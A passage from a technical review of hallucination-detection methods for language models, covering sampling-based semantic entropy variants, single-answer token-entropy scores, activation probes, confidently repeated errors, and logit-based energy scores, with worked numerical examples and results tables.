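Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used Bayesian statistics to manage with fewer answers. Their method works as follows:

1. It starts from a prior belief about how many meanings a question's answers may have, learned from a few hundred other questions.
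2. It draws an answer, finds its meaning and updates its belief about the probability of each meaning.
3. It rules out any distribution that gives a meaning less probability than the model gave to the sampled answers with that meaning.
4. It averages the entropy over the distributions that remain.
5. If these distributions still disagree too much about the entropy, it draws another answer.

With the third step, even a single answer gives information about the entropy. If the model produced "Paris" with probability 0.97, all other meanings together have a probability of at most 0.03, so the entropy must be low. Ordinary semantic entropy is always zero for a single answer. The last step samples fewer answers for easy questions than for hard ones.

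This method needs token probabilities as well as text. Ciosek and colleagues tested it on three models and four datasets, and report that it reached the same AUROC as the 2024 method using 59% as many answers. With exactly two answers per question, its AUROC averaged 0.75, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.76.

The gain probably shrinks with more answers because discrete semantic entropy is coarsest when there are few. With two answers, it can only be 0 or 0.69, which produces many ties, and the Bayesian method uses token probabilities to break them.

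### One answer and its token entropies

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) needs just one answer and no entailment model. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start from the token entropy at each position of the answer. They take the mean and the maximum of these values, and compare both with a reference collection of token entropies from other answers by the same model:

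CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

F(z) is the share of tokens in the reference collection whose entropy is z or lower. Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6. The mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 1.6. If 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.6 or less, and 97% have 1.6 or less, the score is √(0.80 × 0.97) = 0.88. Including the maximum helps when a single name or number has high entropy in an otherwise predictable sentence.

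The original design builds its reference collection only from correct answers, which someone has to identify. A second version uses all answers, so it needs no labels, and it worked just as well. The method can use full logits, but a commercial API's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens are enough. CES is not an energy score because it converts logits to probabilities before computing anything.

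Villani and colleagues tested 80 combinations of ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, including mathematics problems. CES had a median AUROC of 0.653 and beat semantic entropy, which used ten sampled answers, in 72% of the combinations. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the eight benchmarks for the two models that the main text reports in detail.

| Score | Answers used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
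|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 1 | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.675 | 0.640 |

Perplexity, which is decades old and also needs only one answer, has most of the same advantage, with a median AUROC of 0.652, just 0.001 lower than CES's. Villani and colleagues tried 44 ways of combining summary statistics, and the published formula had the best average rank. Choosing the best of 44 could easily account for a lead of 0.001. They used the same answers to build the reference collection and to test the score, but this probably matters less, because the version without labels can't have learned which answers were wrong.

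More surprisingly, semantic entropy did little better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Llama 3 and 0.54 for GPT-4o mini. The answers are worked solutions of up to 256 tokens, and two correct solutions can differ enough in their steps to end up in separate clusters. But over all 80 combinations, a test corrected for multiple comparisons found no significant difference between CES and semantic entropy.

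CES works less well on short answers, since fewer than ten tokens provide little data. Villani and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't detect a false answer that the model gives with high probability, for example because the model's training data were wrong. The token entropies of such an answer look the same as those of a correct one.

### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

A probe on the model's activations can avoid the sampling too. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. For the training data, they had the model answer each question once and saved its activations at one token. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their discrete semantic entropy, and labelled the question "high" or "low" using a threshold that split the entropies into two compact groups.

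Training the probe doesn't require correct answers, so any collection of questions will do. Once trained, the probe needs only the activations from one answer. It can also use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results. The probes predicted the high or low label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

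Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty or only recognised certain types of question. They gave LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

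The probes detected wrong answers less well than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, so their advantage is that they need less computation. Kossen and colleagues mainly compared them with probes trained on correctness. On the datasets used in training, the two types' average AUROCs were within 0.03 of each other. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model.

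One explanation Kossen and colleagues offer is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so it is easier to read from the model's activations than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Another is that a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in its training set the model often gets wrong, a pattern that doesn't carry over to other questions.

### What the measures do with a repeated error

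Suppose the model answers 1871 every time, in the same words and with probability close to one, although the painter was born in 1874.

| Measure | What it reads | Answers per question | Score for the repeated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | Text | 10 | Practically zero |
| SNNE | Text | 10 | Lowest possible |
| Bayesian estimate | Text and token probabilities | 1 or more | Close to zero |
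| CES | Token probabilities | 1 | Low |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | 1 or none | Low, if the probe predicts its target well |

The first four compute their scores from the model's output distribution or from samples of it. If that distribution is as concentrated on 1871 as it would be on a correct answer, no score computed from it can distinguish the wrong answer from a correct one.

The Bayesian estimate and CES have an advantage when the model is slightly less confident. If a model gives 1871 a probability of 0.9, ten sampled answers will all be 1871 about 35% of the time. Semantic entropy is then zero, but the token probabilities still reflect some uncertainty. This helps detect errors only if the model gives its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones.

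The semantic entropy probe takes activations as input, and these could in principle contain information that never reaches the output. But its training data label ten wrong answers of 1871 "low", the same label they would give ten correct answers of 1874. The better the probe predicts semantic entropy, the more closely it reproduces this mistake. A probe trained on correctness can learn to separate the two cases if their activations differ in some consistent way, because its training data label the first wrong and the second right.

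## 2025: Wrong answers given every time

Earlier papers acknowledged that semantic entropy misses wrong answers that a model gives every time, but did not measure how common these errors are or whether other kinds of detector detect them better. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured both. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied the related problem of wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty to questions it can normally answer correctly.

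### Sixteen answers with one meaning

Tan and colleagues start from the greedy answer, which a model produces at temperature zero by always choosing the most likely token. If that answer is wrong, they sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They compare the answers using the same two-way entailment test as semantic entropy. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers match and inconsistent otherwise.

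The rule is strict, and the same wrong answer can count as either kind of error depending on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives the minor painter's birth year as 1871 with probability 0.8 and as 1869 with probability 0.2, each as a single token. The chance that 15 samples all say 1871 is only 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance rises to 40%.

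Tan and colleagues applied this rule to nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. For example, if a small model made 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one made 100 of each, the share would rise from 25% to 50%. All nine models are well behind those of 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

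Some of these errors may be faults in the datasets. If a reference answer is wrong or outdated, a model that gives the right answer every time is marked as making a self-consistent error, and a better model will not make fewer such errors. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic grader's marks by hand and disagreed with only one, but this seems to test whether the grader compares answers properly, not whether the reference answers are true.

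### How detectors score on the two kinds of error

Tan and colleagues tested detection on four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They built two test sets for each model and dataset, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers.

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, with three other methods: length-normalised answer probability, self-evaluation and a probe. Self-evaluation is a simpler form of P(True) in which the model is given only the question and its own answer. The probe is a small neural network that takes the model's activations at the last token as input. They trained the probe either on the dataset used for testing or on the other one.

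The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Answer probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| Self-evaluation | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
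| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

Every detector does worse on self-consistent errors, but semantic entropy drops the most, from close to the best score to no better than guessing. The probes do best, but their training data for this test included self-consistent errors marked as wrong, which gave them an advantage.

Tan and colleagues take the probes' lower scores as a sign that a model's activations do not contain enough information to detect these errors. They may be right, but a small probe can also miss information that is there. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of layer can matter. Chauhan trained simple probes on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, then tested them on questions with no known answer, where the model made something up in all but 36 of 500 responses. A probe on the last layer scored 0.43, while a probe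 on an early layer scored 0.63. Both scores are rough because so few of the responses were acceptable.

### Why semantic entropy scores below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that these wrong answers tend to have lower semantic entropy than right ones, and so appear safer. This is partly because Tan and colleagues kept only errors on which all the samples agreed, so nearly all of these errors should have an entropy at or near the minimum. They did not select the right answers this way, so some of those have higher entropy.

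Suppose every error has an entropy of zero, and so do 90% of the right answers. Each error then ties with 90% of the right answers and ranks below the other 10%. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC is 0.45. If the right answers had to be unanimous too, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, the lowest score, 0.36 for the Mistral model on SciQ, would mean that the samples agreed on about 73% of the right answers. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, which could not happen if every error had an entropy of zero. Perhaps the ten samples used to compute the entropy sometimes included an answer that the 15 samples used for selection did not.

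The selection also affects other figures in the table. Answers that a model repeats tend to have high probabilities, so answer probability is also at a disadvantage when the right answers aren't selected in the same way. In the other column, every error has at least one disagreement among its samples, which makes semantic entropy look better than it is.

When errors of both kinds are present, the AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by each kind's share of the errors, provided the right answers are similar in both. With Tan and colleagues' average figures, semantic entropy would score 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Its overall score can therefore fall as models improve if a larger share of their remaining errors is self-consistent, even when it detects inconsistent errors just as well.

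### The cross-model probe

Different models seem to make different self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large, so it probably answered many of these questions correctly just because it had learned more. Two models of similar size might share more errors.

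Tan and colleagues used this observation to build a detector with a second model, which they call the verifier:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe on its activations produces an error score.
2. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, but writes nothing itself.
3. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's activations, produces a second error score.
4. The software combines the two scores.

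combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the answering model + λ × score from the verifier

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on validation data. If an answer scores 0.3 on the first probe and 0.9 on the verifier's probe, and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.6. The method adds one pass through the verifier, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers from two models.

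In the main test, Qwen 2.5 14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen 2.5 14B. On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset. On inconsistent errors, the averages rose less, from 0.91 to 0.94 and from 0.89 to 0.92 respectively, so self-consistent errors remained harder to detect but by a smaller margin.

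Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers on the self-consistent errors that Qwen 2.5 7B made on SciQ. Without a verifier, the AUROC was 0.825.

| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The probe on the small Llama model does slightly worse alone than the probe on the answering model, but the two together do better than either, so they must make partly different mistakes. With the large verifiers, most of the gain comes from the verifier alone. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the best λ is 1, so the detector uses only the verifier's activations, and a bigger model is checking a smaller one. Someone who already uses the strongest available model can't do this. The differences between verifiers are also small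 enough that some may be due to chance.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues call the errors they study CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They count any answer that fails to match the reference as a hallucination, after some filtering. A CHOKE error has to pass three tests:

1. Knowledge: the model sees the question after three solved examples and answers it six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. All six answers must match the reference answer exactly.
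2. Error: the researchers put a different introduction before the same question, and the model's greedy answer is now wrong.
3. Certainty: the model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

The prompts began with one of two introductions. In one, someone who sounds like a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard exam that they only need to pass. Alice asks the questions, Bob "will try his best", and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The child's request is the better test, because the story about Bob, the weaker student, could be read as an invitation to give mediocre answers.

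Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy from ten samples, where low entropy means high certainty. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it.

Suppose four right answers have certainties of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four wrong answers have certainties of 0.92, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 counts one of the four wrong answers (0.92) as certain and one of the four right answers (0.4) as uncertain. Any threshold below 0.6 or above 0.8 makes more than these two mistakes.

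The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold. Wrong answers are rare in their data, so the best threshold would have been lower with the natural proportions, and more errors would have counted as certain.

The study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty scores above the threshold. The scores for wrong answers from the larger Gemma 2 27B were similar to or slightly higher than those from Gemma 2 9B.

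These errors are uncommon as a share of all questions. With the child's introduction, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong and 18,916 right answers to TriviaQA questions on which it had passed the knowledge test. About 20% of the wrong answers, or some 140, had a first-token probability above the approximate threshold of 0.5. These were 0.7% of the questions.

A threshold of 0.5 also shows that "certain" is relative here. It means more certain than the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and some errors will exceed that cut-off unless it separates them perfectly. The paper prints six examples of CHOKE errors. The three from base models have probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, while the three from instruction-tuned models have 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, which are much closer to what "certain" ordinarily means.

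Two of the six examples are arguably not errors. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the correct ecological term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". The instruction-tuned Gemma named Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. Simhi and colleagues had already removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors with rules meant to catch synonyms and similar cases, but the rules evidently missed some. Mislabelled answers like these would tend to look confident, because they are reasonable answers to the questions.

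Instruction tuning increased the certainty of wrong answers. In the same test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues found similar shifts for Llama and Gemma, and concluded that certainty is less reliable for detecting errors in instruction-tuned models. The shift alone does not prove this, because it would not affect detection if the certainty of right answers rose just as much.

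Refusing to answer when certainty is low does not remove these errors. In the version published in November 2025, Simhi and colleagues report that a probe-based method worked better on these errors than existing methods.

### Do the same errors return under another prompt?

Some wrong answers would land above the threshold by chance. To check that chance was not the full explanation, Simhi and colleagues compared the CHOKE errors from the two introductions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of the same size from all the wrong answers to compute the similarity expected by chance.

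The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, with first-token probability as the measure of certainty. The last column comes from the paper's appendix and uses equally large groups of the least certain errors for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Most certain errors | Random errors | Least certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, TriviaQA | 27% | 4% | 18% |
| Mistral base, Natural Questions | 35% | 13% | 29% |
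| Mistral instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The overlap between the most certain errors was well above chance for all models, datasets and measures. But the least certain errors also overlapped more than randomly chosen ones, presumably because a question that makes a model unsure under one introduction tends to make it unsure under the other. Much of the extra overlap in the base models is therefore not specific to high certainty. In the instruction-tuned models, the most certain errors overlapped about twice as much as the least certain ones, which is stronger evidence that the most certain errors form a distinct group.

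The highest overlap was a Jaccard similarity of 36%. Two sets of 100 questions with that similarity share 53 questions, so almost half of the confident errors under one introduction were not confident errors under the other. By definition, none of the confident errors occur under the plain prompt used for the knowledge test.

CHOKE errors are therefore a different class from the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. A self-consistent error is one the model repeats across samples from one prompt, whether or not it can answer correctly under another, while a CHOKE error requires that it can. The two classes overlap when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample under the child's introduction but the right one under the plain prompt. Asking in a different way could then reveal the error.

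*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, used more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and explicit instructions to be accurate. Under these prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, and to 7% to 12% of such questions from Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

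The follow-up also tested whether the right answer was still available inside the model. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the model's activations while it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model could normally answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly. The gap between these rates supports the distinction between the two groups, though the method failed on most errors in both.

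### Possible causes: misconceptions and default answers

Neither 2025 study establishes why models make confident errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, and leave testing both explanations to future experiments.

Some indirect evidence links repeated wrong answers to misconceptions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions, varying the prompts. They counted an answer as persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most errors were persistent on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Many more errors changed with the prompt on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama 2 13B Chat, for instance, gave more than one answer to 22% of the TruthfulQA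 questions and 61% of the Med-HALT questions.

One would expect this if models learn popular falsehoods thoroughly and guess at obscure medical facts. But the researchers varied the prompts differently in the two tests. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the solved examples that came before the question, while for Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, which may affect a model's answers more. They also did not check whether the misconceptions appear in the models' training data.

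They found that uncertainty scores follow whether an answer persists more closely than whether it is true. They tested four detectors on three datasets, comparing average scores across the 16 models. The scores differed significantly between persistent and changing answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, no detector separated right from wrong answers significantly.

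Chauhan suggests another source of repeated errors. When a question follows a fixed pattern, such as "What is X's occupation?", and the model has little information about X, it may give the most common answer for that pattern, such as "politician". That would explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both confident and consistent on about 30% of questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects. However, this 30% seems to include right answers, and Chauhan does not report how often the models gave such default answers, so the explanation is still conjecture.

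### Possible causes: rewards for guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that training and evaluation reward models for guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A model trained or selected for its score should therefore always answer.

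This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it gives the same wrong answer each time. Ganesh and colleagues list confident guessing as one cause of errors that change with the prompt.

However, training that rewards only correct answers could also lead a model to give the same answer every time. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, 1871 has a 40% chance of being right, 1869 has a 35% chance and 1880 has a 25% chance. The model would be right 34.5% of the time if it sampled its answers in these proportions (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²), but 40% of the time if it always answered 1871. Training would therefore push it towards always answering 1871. When that answer was wrong, which would be often, the model would repeat it every time it was asked. None of these studies tested this theoretical argument.

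### Possible causes: training that narrows the answers

There is more direct evidence that post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant, makes a model's answers less varied. This can turn an inconsistent error into a consistent one, though it does not necessarily make the answers worse. If post-training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.97, the chance of getting it in ten out of ten samples rises from 0.6% to 74%.

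Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared base and post-trained models by sampling ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1. Liu measured the share of single-cluster cases, questions on which all ten answers fall into one cluster. For Qwen3 14B, the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the post-trained one.

To find out which training stage was responsible, Liu tested a series of models from successive stages. The share was zero for the base model and 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It rose to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Average token entropy fell over the same stages, from 1.18 to 1.06 to 0.78 nats. DPO thus seems to narrow the answers more than supervised fine-tuning does, although the series had few single-cluster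 cases.

The effect of post-training varies greatly between models. Qwen3 had 28.5% single-cluster cases, but the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B had 5.5%, Mistral 7B had 1.0%, and Tulu 3, which also went through DPO, had 0.5%.

Liu's way of clustering makes the exact figures doubtful. It puts two answers together if their similarity, measured by shared pairs of adjacent characters, is at least 0.4. "He was born in 1871" and "He was born in 1869" have a similarity of 0.79, so they would count as one answer even though they contradict each other. The method therefore partly measures how uniform the wording is, and post-trained models may phrase their answers more uniformly than base models. A second method, based on the similarity of text embeddings, put all the answers to a question in a single cluster for 79% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 40% for the character method.

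The results for longer answers also conflict. In a test on 50 questions, the share of single-cluster cases fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens. But Liu also reports a share of 33.5% on 200 questions at the 200-token limit. The comparison between base and post-trained models suggests that post-training somewhat narrows the range of answers, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many factual errors become self-consistent as a result.

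## 2020 to early 2025: The case for raw logits

When a model gives the same answer in every sample, the probabilities of its tokens are usually close to one, whether the answer is right or wrong. The logits behind those probabilities can still differ widely between answers. Energy scores depend on the assumption that these differences reflect how much the model has learned about the subject.

### What softmax discards

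In the example about Australia's capital, the logits were 12, 8 and 5. Logits of 5, 1 and −2 have the same gaps and so lead to the same probabilities. What differs is the total by which softmax divides. The logarithm of that total is the log-partition term:

log-partition term = ln( sum of exp(logit) over all tokens )

It is 12.019 for the first set of logits and 5.019 for the second. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula splits a token's logit into two parts:

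logit = ln p(token) + log-partition term

For "Canberra", this gives 12 = −0.019 + 12.019 in the first case and 5 = −0.019 + 5.019 in the second.

As a token's probability p rises from 0.9 to 1, ln p increases by only 0.105. If two tokens in this range have logits that differ by 3, the log-partition term accounts for at least 2.89 of the difference. Later energy scores, whether they add up logits over a cluster or compare them across steps, therefore depend heavily on this term when the model is confident.

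Softmax does not discard the whole term, however, because the term itself has two parts:

log-partition term = mean logit + average of −ln p over the whole vocabulary

In the example, the mean logit is 8.333 in the first case and 1.333 in the second, while the other part is 3.686 in both. Anyone with the full set of probabilities can calculate the other part. Softmax discards only the mean logit, a single number per position that describes the overall level of the logits.

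A shift adds the same number to every logit, which changes their level but not the probabilities. A rescaling multiplies or divides every logit by the same number, as the temperature setting does. It also changes the gaps between logits, and therefore the probabilities.

### Classifiers as energy-based models

The idea that the discarded level could be useful comes from research on image classifiers, which also use softmax and compute one logit per class, such as "cat" or "truck". *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same logits can define how probable an image is.

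An energy-based model assigns every possible input a number called its energy, and treats inputs with lower energy as more probable. The probability of an input is proportional to exp(−energy). Grathwohl and colleagues defined the energy of an image as the negative log-partition term of its logits:

energy = −ln( sum of exp(logit) over all classes )

Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the classifier's prediction, but under this definition it changes the probability of the image. Grathwohl and colleagues called this an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits. They used it by training their network both to classify images and to lower the energy of real images while raising the energy of images it had generated.

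Even after this training, the network's softmax confidence, the probability it gave to the most likely class, identified unfamiliar images better than the energy did. The network learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then had to tell such photographs from other images. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.89 against pictures of house numbers and 0.79 against celebrity portraits, while the energy reached 0.67 and 0.75.

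### Energy scores for unfamiliar images

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, applied the same energy formula to ordinary classifiers without the extra training. They argued that softmax confidence hides useful information because its logarithm is the sum of the largest logit and the energy. Familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so the two partly cancel. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had almost the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

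The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested on six sets of unfamiliar images, including textures, house numbers and photographs of places. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-10: accepted | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: accepted | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
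|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned | 8.5% | 0.983 | 58.1% | 0.852 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 0.989 | 47.6% | 0.885 |

Compared with softmax confidence, the plain energy score reduced the share of accepted images by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but improved the AUROC by only 0.01. Its AUROC was lower on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers.

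The fine-tuned energy score requires further training of the classifier, using a large collection of other images. This training penalizes energy that is too high for a familiar image or too low for an unfamiliar one. The penalty gives the energy level a meaning, whereas the plain score uses whatever level ordinary training happened to produce. Most of the improvement seems to come from the additional images, because fine-tuning softmax confidence with them helps nearly as much on CIFAR-10.

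Similar methods also worked for text classifiers. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) added energy training to RoBERTa, a model that classifies sentences. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.102 to between 0.063 and 0.073, depending on how they defined the energy. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that energy identified user requests outside a classifier's categories better than softmax confidence did.

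### LogTokU: treating logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, brought the argument to language models that generate text. They call their method LogTokU, for "logits-induced token uncertainty". It needs only one answer and distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when several tokens are similarly good candidates.
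- Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when the model has little evidence for any token.

The main example for LogTokU is a request for the name of a US president. LLaMA 2 gave its most likely first token a probability of only 0.377, because many names would be right. A detector based on probability would flag the answer. LogTokU is meant to recognise high aleatoric uncertainty (AU) with low epistemic uncertainty (EU) as a case where the model has evidence for more than one good answer. Low AU with high EU is more dangerous, because the model favours one token despite having little evidence.

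To separate the two, LogTokU treats the K largest logits at a position as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Its parameters behave like counts. After two sightings of one outcome and one of another, the best estimate is two to one, but it is uncertain. After 2,000 and 1,000 sightings, the ratio is the same but the estimate is much firmer. With α_k for the k-th largest logit and α_0 for the sum of the K logits, the formulas are:

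AU = − sum over k of (α_k / α_0) × ( ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1) )

EU = K / sum over k of (α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The table applies the formulas to the two sets of logits above, with the negative logit counted as zero evidence.

| Logits | Probability of "Canberra" | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 5 | 0.981 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
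| 5, 1, −2 | 0.981 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

EU is three times as high for the lower logits, as intended. But AU also changes, although Ma and colleagues present it as a measure of how the tokens compare with each other. In the first row, AU is close to 1.06, the value for three equal logits with the same sum, even though "Canberra" has a probability of 98%. This is because AU depends on the ratios between logits, and 12 is 48% of 25, while softmax probabilities depend on the differences between them.

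The comparison with counts has the same weakness, because softmax probabilities change when all the inputs are multiplied by the same number. Counts of 1 and 2 represent the same proportions as counts of 1,000 and 2,000, but softmax turns the first pair into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and the second into practically 0 and 1.

### How well LogTokU detected wrong answers

LogTokU defines the reliability of a token as 1 / (AU × EU), and the reliability of an answer as the average over its least reliable tokens. Ma and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, with six models from the LLaMA 2 and Llama 3 families. In the main test, they counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, an automatic measure of text similarity, put it close enough to a reference answer. In a second test, they graded answers by having Llama 3 8B compare them with the reference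 answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

| Score | Answers used | BLEURT grading | Grading by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogTokU | 1 | 0.730 | 0.610 |
| Token entropy | 1 | 0.675 | 0.582 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.544 | 0.569 |

LogTokU came first on all six models with BLEURT grading and on five with the second grader. On the sixth, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, discrete semantic entropy was slightly ahead. LogTokU's average lead over token entropy was also half as large with the second grader, which is probably the more accurate measure of whether an answer is true. An AUROC of 0.61 is also low. The lead depends on how many tokens the average includes. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, LogTokU was 0.07 to 0.12 ahead of token entropy when the average covered the one to 25 least reliable tokens, but only 0.003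 ahead when it covered all tokens.

Another experiment tested EU alone. The models had to name the emotion in a tweet, and could name a second one for extra credit at the risk of losing points. For all six models, using EU to decide when to add the second emotion gave results 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points better than using probability or entropy. However, the baselines are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, one added a second emotion when the highest probability was high and the other when entropy was high, which are nearly opposite rules.

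### Why the loss does not fix the level

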